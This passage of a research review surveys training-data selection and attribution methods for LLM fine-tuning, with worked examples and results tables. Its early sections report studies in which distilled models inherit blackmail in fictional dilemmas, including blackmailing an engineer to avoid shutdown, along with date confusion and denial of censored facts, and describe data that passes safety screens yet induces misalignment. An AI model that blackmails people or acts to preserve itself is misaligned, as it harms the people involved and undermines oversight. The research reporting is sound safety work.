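- The remaining data carry the trait in a hidden form, although they seem unrelated to it. Researchers call this subliminal learning.
- The data lead the model to identify as Gemini, and it then takes on whatever its pretraining text associated with Gemini.
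- The remaining responses still suggest a general character, and that character includes the trait.
- The training prompts don't cover the situation in which the trait appears, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining.
- Certain prompts distort what the model learns, however good the responses are.
- Pretraining has fixed the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data would remove it.

To narrow these down, Engels and Nanda kept the prompts the same and changed the teacher, the model that writes the responses. They took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on responses from different teachers. They then tested for three traits: doubting that the year is 2026, blackmailing someone in a contrived scenario, and expressing distress when a user repeatedly says the model is wrong.

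When trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model doubted the date and blackmailed people. It largely stopped doing both when trained on the responses from Olmo's own training data, so neither pretraining alone nor the prompts alone caused these two traits. Distress, however, depended much more on the prompts than on the teacher that supplied the responses.

Subliminal learning is also an unlikely cause. Anthropic demonstrated it with teachers and students that began as the same model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash began as different models. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the effect depends on LoRA. The main remaining candidates are mild versions of the trait and a general character, and the experiments don't show which is right.

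The most useful result came from small groups of prompts. For 540 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two responses involved roleplay. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with Olmo's eliminated the blackmail, but deleting the prompts hardly changed the blackmail rate. Date confusion followed the same pattern with 734 prompts whose responses mentioned a date.

Arthur Conmy found much the same with open models in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*. Conmy fine-tuned a Nemotron model on 20,000 responses from Gemma 4, which blackmails almost every time in one version of the scenario. This raised Nemotron's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 prompts related to roleplay left the rate at 26%, while replacing their responses with ones from a Qwen model cut it to 9%. Almost none of the trait transferred to two smaller models, so these results may not apply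 to every student model.

Another of Conmy's experiments shows that the harmful data may have little to do with the trait. A small Llama model learned from a Qwen model that often denies facts the Chinese government censors. A filter removed the only four responses about China it found among the 20,000, but the Llama model still denied about 35% of the facts in a test, up from 1% before training. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers reduced this to about 5%.

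When examples are deleted, the model generalises from the teacher's other responses, whereas replacing them shows it what to do instead. Deleting the roleplay examples could therefore achieve nothing, even if a score correctly identifies them as promoting blackmail. Leave-one-out values have the same weakness with duplicates. Engels and Nanda similarly point out that methods for tracing behaviour to training data usually estimate the effect of removing a few examples, which is close to zero if any large part of the dataset is enough to produce the trait.

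Scoring examples one at a time can also miss data that do harm only in combination. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave.

### Narrow target sets

If deletion isn't enough, a developer can add examples of good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) show in *Teaching Claude Why* how choosing these examples with a target set of test cases can mislead the developer. They wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

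The first training set contained about 10,000 conversations that closely resembled the test, and the model behaved well in all of them. Training on these lowered Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to 3%, and with more of this data it fell to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

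A very different dataset, made up of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked better. With 3 million tokens of this advice, the model did as well on the original test as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and it did better in the wider audit. Response quality mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the model misbehaved 19% of the time on the test.

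Kutasov and colleagues chose these datasets by hand, without gradient scores. An accurate influence score might have favoured the advice data, which produced more improvement per token on the same test. But a target set made from that test does not measure behaviour elsewhere, so enough test-like data would have scored just as well, and the score could not have shown that only one dataset's improvement would carry over.

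Production models showed the same problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from those cases, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A developer who selects data for safe behaviour therefore needs to audit the model on cases that played no part in the selection.

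## Whether a score holds for other models, stages of training and subsets

Developers usually score each example once, often with a small model, and keep the top-ranked examples. This works only if the score would be about the same for the model they want to train, later in training, and when the example is combined with the others selected.

### Scoring with a smaller model

An early test of this was Superfiltering, which used GPT-2 to choose data for the much larger LLaMA-2 models. It ranks examples by instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which compares the perplexity of the response with and without the prompt:

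IFD = perplexity(y | x) / perplexity(y)

If the prompt lowers the response's perplexity from 8 to 4, the IFD is 0.5. A value near 1 means the prompt hardly helps the model predict the response, so the example counts as hard. According to Yuan and colleagues, the rankings from GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 were highly correlated for both perplexity and IFD.

Two models' scores can correlate highly over the whole pool and still lead to quite different selections. If the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, only about half of the top 5% for one model are also in the top 5% for the other. Difficulty scores probably carry over between models better than fit scores. Zhang and colleagues choose each response with the model they will train, because they think a response should match what that model learned in pretraining. A small model from another family could easily give different responses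 the highest scores.

*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares selecting 5% of Dolly using TracIn gradient scores from the target model with selecting 5% using scores from a smaller model of the same family. For all four target models, the smaller model's selection gave worse results, by 0.9 to 2.2 points on average over MMLU, BBH and TydiQA.

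IProX makes a proxy by compressing the target model. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which IProX replaces with the product of two thinner matrices. For example, replacing a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a 4,096 × 1,000 matrix and a 1,000 × 4,096 matrix reduces the number of entries from 16.8 million to 8.2 million.

The standard way to choose the thin matrices keeps their product as close to W as possible. In a small test network, this preserved the loss fairly well but damaged the influence ranking much sooner. IProX instead looks at what an error E in the weights does to each example's loss. If δ is the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's output, the effect is about

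δᵀEh

IProX minimizes the average square of this number. It then briefly trains the compressed model to bring its gradients and output probabilities closer to those of the target model. The table shows average test scores, with each proxy's parameter count in brackets.

| Target model | Scores from the target itself | Smaller model of the family | Smallest IProX | Largest IProX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
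| Llama3.2-3B | 49.1 | 47.4 (1B) | 47.5 (1.3B) | 49.0 (2.5B) |
| Gemma3-4B | 45.2 | 44.1 (1B) | 45.7 (1.6B) | 47.1 (3B) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.7 | 63.8 (1.7B) | 64.2 (1.5B) | 65.3 (3.1B) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.2 | 59.1 (1.5B) | 60.4 (3.3B) | 61.6 (5.8B) |

Much of the improvement comes from using a larger proxy. For Llama, the smallest IProX proxy was only 0.2 points better than the ready-made 1B model. Computing the scores took about 90 minutes with the full Llama model, 40 with the 1B model, and 43 to 51 with IProX, including the time to build the proxy.

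In three of the four families, the largest proxy also chose better data than the target model itself. That shouldn't happen if the target model's own scores are the best guide, so either chance explains part of the difference or how well a proxy chooses data doesn't depend on matching those scores exactly. The main comparison also has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much any of the scores helped.

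Compression also has limits. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models deteriorated sharply once the rank of the thin matrices fell below about 10% of the original, so a compressed copy of a very large model would still be far bigger than GPT-2.

### How an example's effect fades

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, ask how the final loss would change if the model skipped an example at one step and the rest of the run used the same data. Skipping an example with gradient g shifts the parameters by ηg. Each later step then changes this shift. With plain gradient descent, a step multiplies it by I − ηH, where H is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. By the end of the run, the shift is approximately

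e = (I − ηH at the last step) · … · (I − ηH at the next step) · ηg

Wang and colleagues call e the data value embedding. Its inner product with the target gradient at the end of training estimates how much the target loss would rise without the example. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature is 1, each later step removes a tenth of the remaining effect, leaving 35% after ten steps and 0.5% after 50. The effect doesn't fade in directions where the loss is flat.

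The curvature comes from the examples in later batches. A standard approximation turns the formula into

e(z) = ηg(z) − η · Σ over later examples z′ of [g(z′) · g(z)] · e(z′)

Later examples with similar gradients therefore reduce the effect of z. Suppose example B appears twice, with the same gradient of length 1 each time and a learning rate of 0.5. The first copy has half the effect of the second. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from forgetting. The model retains what it learned from the first copy, but it would have learned that from the second copy anyway.

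The method computes the embeddings backwards from the last step, where e is ηg. For Pythia-410M, a small language model, this took less than a fifteenth as long as an efficient influence-function method, and both methods needed about 170 gigabytes of storage.

The researchers found three stages of influence while pretraining Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. Batches had a very large effect on the final model for a short time at the start, when the loss was falling fast. The effects were then small for a long stretch before growing slowly until the end, as fewer later examples remained to replace what the model had learned from each batch.

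Selection may be worth the compute only during parts of training. Researchers chose batches by how similar their gradients were to those of a validation set. Doing this only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked nearly as well as doing it throughout. Restricting it to the first 4% of the run gave about half of the improvement.

Fine-tuning may not have the same stages, since it starts from a model that has already been through the first one. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. In the tests described earlier, Deng, Hu and colleagues found similar estimates less accurate than a version based on AdamW.

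### Examples that help early and harm later

An example's effect can also reverse during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, and later mammals from birds. During the first stage, training on the dog lowered the loss on the sparrow, because both are animals. During the second, it raised that loss. Retraining the network without the dog showed a similar pattern.

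In further tests, the researchers left an example out of training for only a short period. The loss changed most when that period covered the peak of the example's measured influence.

The effect of some examples also reversed in Pythia models. Very early in training, seeing either opening or closing marks, such as brackets, helped the model learn the other kind, but this became harmful as the model learned to tell them apart. In another experiment, the researchers gave extra weight to text with repeated patterns. The model learned to continue such patterns sooner when the extra weight came just as this ability began to form than when it came earlier.

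TracIn and LESS add up scores over checkpoints, which may be a problem when an example's score changes sign during training. With equal learning rates, an example with inner products of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.7 at three checkpoints gets a total of zero, the same as an example that never has any effect. Yet the first example would be worth using early in the run and leaving out later. Lee and colleagues raise the possibility of such cancellation, but their experiments don't cover fine-tuning.

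Some evidence suggests that rankings change during fine-tuning. *LEAD* (Lin, Qi and colleagues, 2025) selected data in several rounds from a pool of about 600,000 examples. Of the 15,000 examples that scored highest at the start, 98% were still in the top 15,000 in round 4, but this share fell to 67% in later rounds. Some of this change is intended, because the score falls once the model has learned an example.

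### Two copies of the same example

Selecting the top-ranked examples assumes that the value of a set is the sum of its examples' values. This is nearly true for a very small step, because the examples' inner products with the target gradient add. For larger steps, the curvature term also matters, and it depends on the combined parameter change from all the selected examples.

Suppose the target gradient is (1, 0) and the curvature is 1 in every direction. A step of 0.5 on B, whose gradient is (0.8, 0.6), lowers the target loss by 0.275. Adding an equal step on an exact copy of B brings the total reduction to only 0.300. Replacing the copy with F, whose gradient is (0.8, −0.6), brings the total to 0.480, even though F has the same inner product and cosine with the target as the copy. The Shapley value divides the credit between two copies but gives them equal scores, so selecting by rank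 will tend to keep both or drop both.

Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, include this overlap in the selection rule. Their rule, Graph Cut, adds one example at a time, always choosing the candidate z with the largest gain. For a single checkpoint, leaving out the learning rate, the gain is:

gain = relevance(z) − 2λ · Σ over selected examples z′ of [1 + cos(g(z), g(z′))]

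Relevance is the sum of the candidate's cosine similarities with the target examples, and λ sets the penalty for resembling examples already selected. The objective is submodular, so a candidate's gain never increases as the selection grows.

With one target example, λ = 0.1 and B already selected, the copy has a gain of 0.40 and F has 0.54, so the rule picks F. With λ = 1, the copy's gain drops to −3.2, below the −2.6 of D, the wrong answer, so the penalty must stay small. In the researchers' tests, a small λ worked best, although accuracy varied by only 1.1 points over a fifty-fold range of λ.

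The complete method also adds as many as ten machine-written examples to cover parts of the target gradient that the selection misses. The table shows LLaMA-2-7B's percentage accuracy on MMLU with examples selected from the same kind of 270,000-example pool that LESS used.

| Share of the pool | Random | LESS | Complete method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| 1% | 45.9 | 46.3 | 48.5 |
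| 0.5% | 45.0 | 45.2 | 47.9 |

LESS beat random selection by 3.7 points with 5% of the pool but by only 0.2 with 0.5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to redundancy, since each near-copy fills a larger share of a small selection. A separate test at the 0.5% budget supports this. Taking the top-ranked examples by the researchers' own gradient scores gave 45.9%, and switching to Graph Cut raised this to 47.4%. The machine-written examples added the last half point.

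Graph Cut still depends on good gradients. When the warm-up run used 0.5% of the pool instead of 5%, the selection did worse than a random one. A 10% warm-up added 0.6 points but doubled the compute needed for the warm-up. BM25, a simple word search, scored 39.8% on BBH, close to the complete method's 40.1%.

Training on two examples can also lower the target loss by more than the sum of their separate effects if the inner product of their gradients is negative. With the same step size and curvature as before, a step on an example with the gradient (0.4, −0.8) lowers the target loss by 0.100 on its own. Added to the step on B, it increases the total reduction by 0.140, from 0.275 to 0.415.

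### What a selection leaves for later training

Developers often fine-tune a model in several stages, so a selection affects where the next stage starts. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 0) now and (0, 1) in the next stage. A step of 0.1 on either B or F lowers the current target loss by about 0.08, but the step on B lowers the next stage's loss by 0.06, while the step on F raises it by 0.06. F was the better partner for B in the current stage, and a score computed for that stage can't account for the increase in the next stage's loss.

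*The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Zeng and Yang, 2026) derives a general version of this argument and compares selection methods over five stages: general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety. Each method selects 25% of the data. In the table, learning speed is the area under the early part of the next stage's learning curve, and forgetting is the average drop from the best earlier scores.

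| Selection | Current score | Learning speed in the next stage | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 |
| Gradient-based | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 |
| Utility and diversity | 62.0 | 0.62 | 5.5 |
| LHAS | 61.4 | 0.67 | 3.9 |

Selecting examples by highest loss gave almost the same current score as selecting by utility and diversity, but led to slower learning and more forgetting. The researchers' own method, LHAS, starts from the utility-and-diversity score. It adds bonuses for skills that earlier selections neglected and for similarity to a small sample of likely future tasks, and subtracts a penalty for repeatedly choosing the same skill or gradient direction.

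However, the paper doesn't name the model and describes the results as coming from "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics", so it's unclear whether the researchers fine-tuned a real model or ran a simulation. Bach and colleagues did use real models, and their results fit the same pattern. Training on the examples with the largest gradients weakened the models' safe behaviour most.

### When scoring pays for itself

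To estimate the cost of scoring, take one epoch of training on the whole pool as the unit of compute. A forward pass over the pool then takes about a third of a unit, and computing a gradient for every example takes about one. Suppose the developer trains for four epochs, selects 5% of the pool and, for the gradient methods, runs a four-epoch warm-up on another 5%. The estimates are:

| Approach | Warm-up | Scoring | Final training | Total |
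|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Random 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Loss, one forward pass | 0 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| Gradients at one checkpoint | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Gradients at four checkpoints | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| Gradients at four checkpoints, proxy at half the cost | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Selecting data once with four checkpoints, as in LESS, takes more compute than training on the whole pool and 22 times as much as training on a random 5%. The reason to do it must therefore be to get a better model rather than to save compute. Using one checkpoint avoids most of this compute, but it lowered the average score by 1.5 points in Xia and colleagues' tests.

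The compute per target falls if the developer needs a separate model for each of several targets, because the candidates' gradients can be reused for all of them. For ten targets, the total is about 6.2 units, compared with 40 for training on the whole pool ten times. Reusing the gradients for a different base model would also save compute, but the scores may not carry over between models.

Storage is a smaller problem only because LESS compresses the gradients to 17.7 gigabytes. Uncompressed gradients for the same pool and four checkpoints would take 216 terabytes, for an add-on with 100 million parameters at two bytes per number.

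### Reusing the losses from training

Methods that select new data during training face the scoring cost again in every round. According to Lin and colleagues, scoring their pool by IFD took 98 hours per round. LEAD needs one initial pass, which took 10.3 hours, and then reuses the losses that training computes anyway. (It also sorts the pool into groups by IFD beforehand, which the paper treats as a separate, one-off step.)

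These losses are slightly out of date, because training computes them just before it updates the model. They also vary by chance. LEAD corrects for both:

score = (1 − b) · (latest loss + predicted change) + b · previous score

The predicted change is calculated from the sizes and directions of earlier gradients. If the latest loss is 2.0, the predicted change is −0.1, the previous score is 2.4 and b = 0.1, the new score is 1.95. The prediction is an average for a group of examples, so it can't show which of them the model has learned. Training also produces no new losses for examples it hasn't used.

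In each round, LEAD first picks one of seven difficulty groups using a bandit algorithm, which tries different groups and increasingly favours those that have given higher rewards. The reward is the fall in a group's scores after training on it, which is a measure of learnability. LEAD then takes the highest-scoring examples from each type of task within the chosen group, so the final choice depends on challenge.

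With 15,000 examples, or 2.5% of the pool, LEAD beat both random selection and the full pool for all three models. The table shows the average of the four test scores published for each model.

| Model | Random | Full pool | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 57.6 | 60.3 | 66.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.6 | 52.5 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 66.5 | 67.3 | 72.6 |

Some of the averages printed in the paper differ from these and don't match the paper's individual scores. More than half of LEAD's advantage over random selection comes from one test, TydiQA.

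The reused losses also account for only part of the lead. When Lin and colleagues kept the groups and the bandit algorithm but chose examples at random within each group, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 63.3, which is 5.8 points above ordinary random selection. Choosing by LEAD's score added another 3.3 points. Using the latest loss without the two corrections gave 64.3, so most of that 3.3-point gain came from the corrections.
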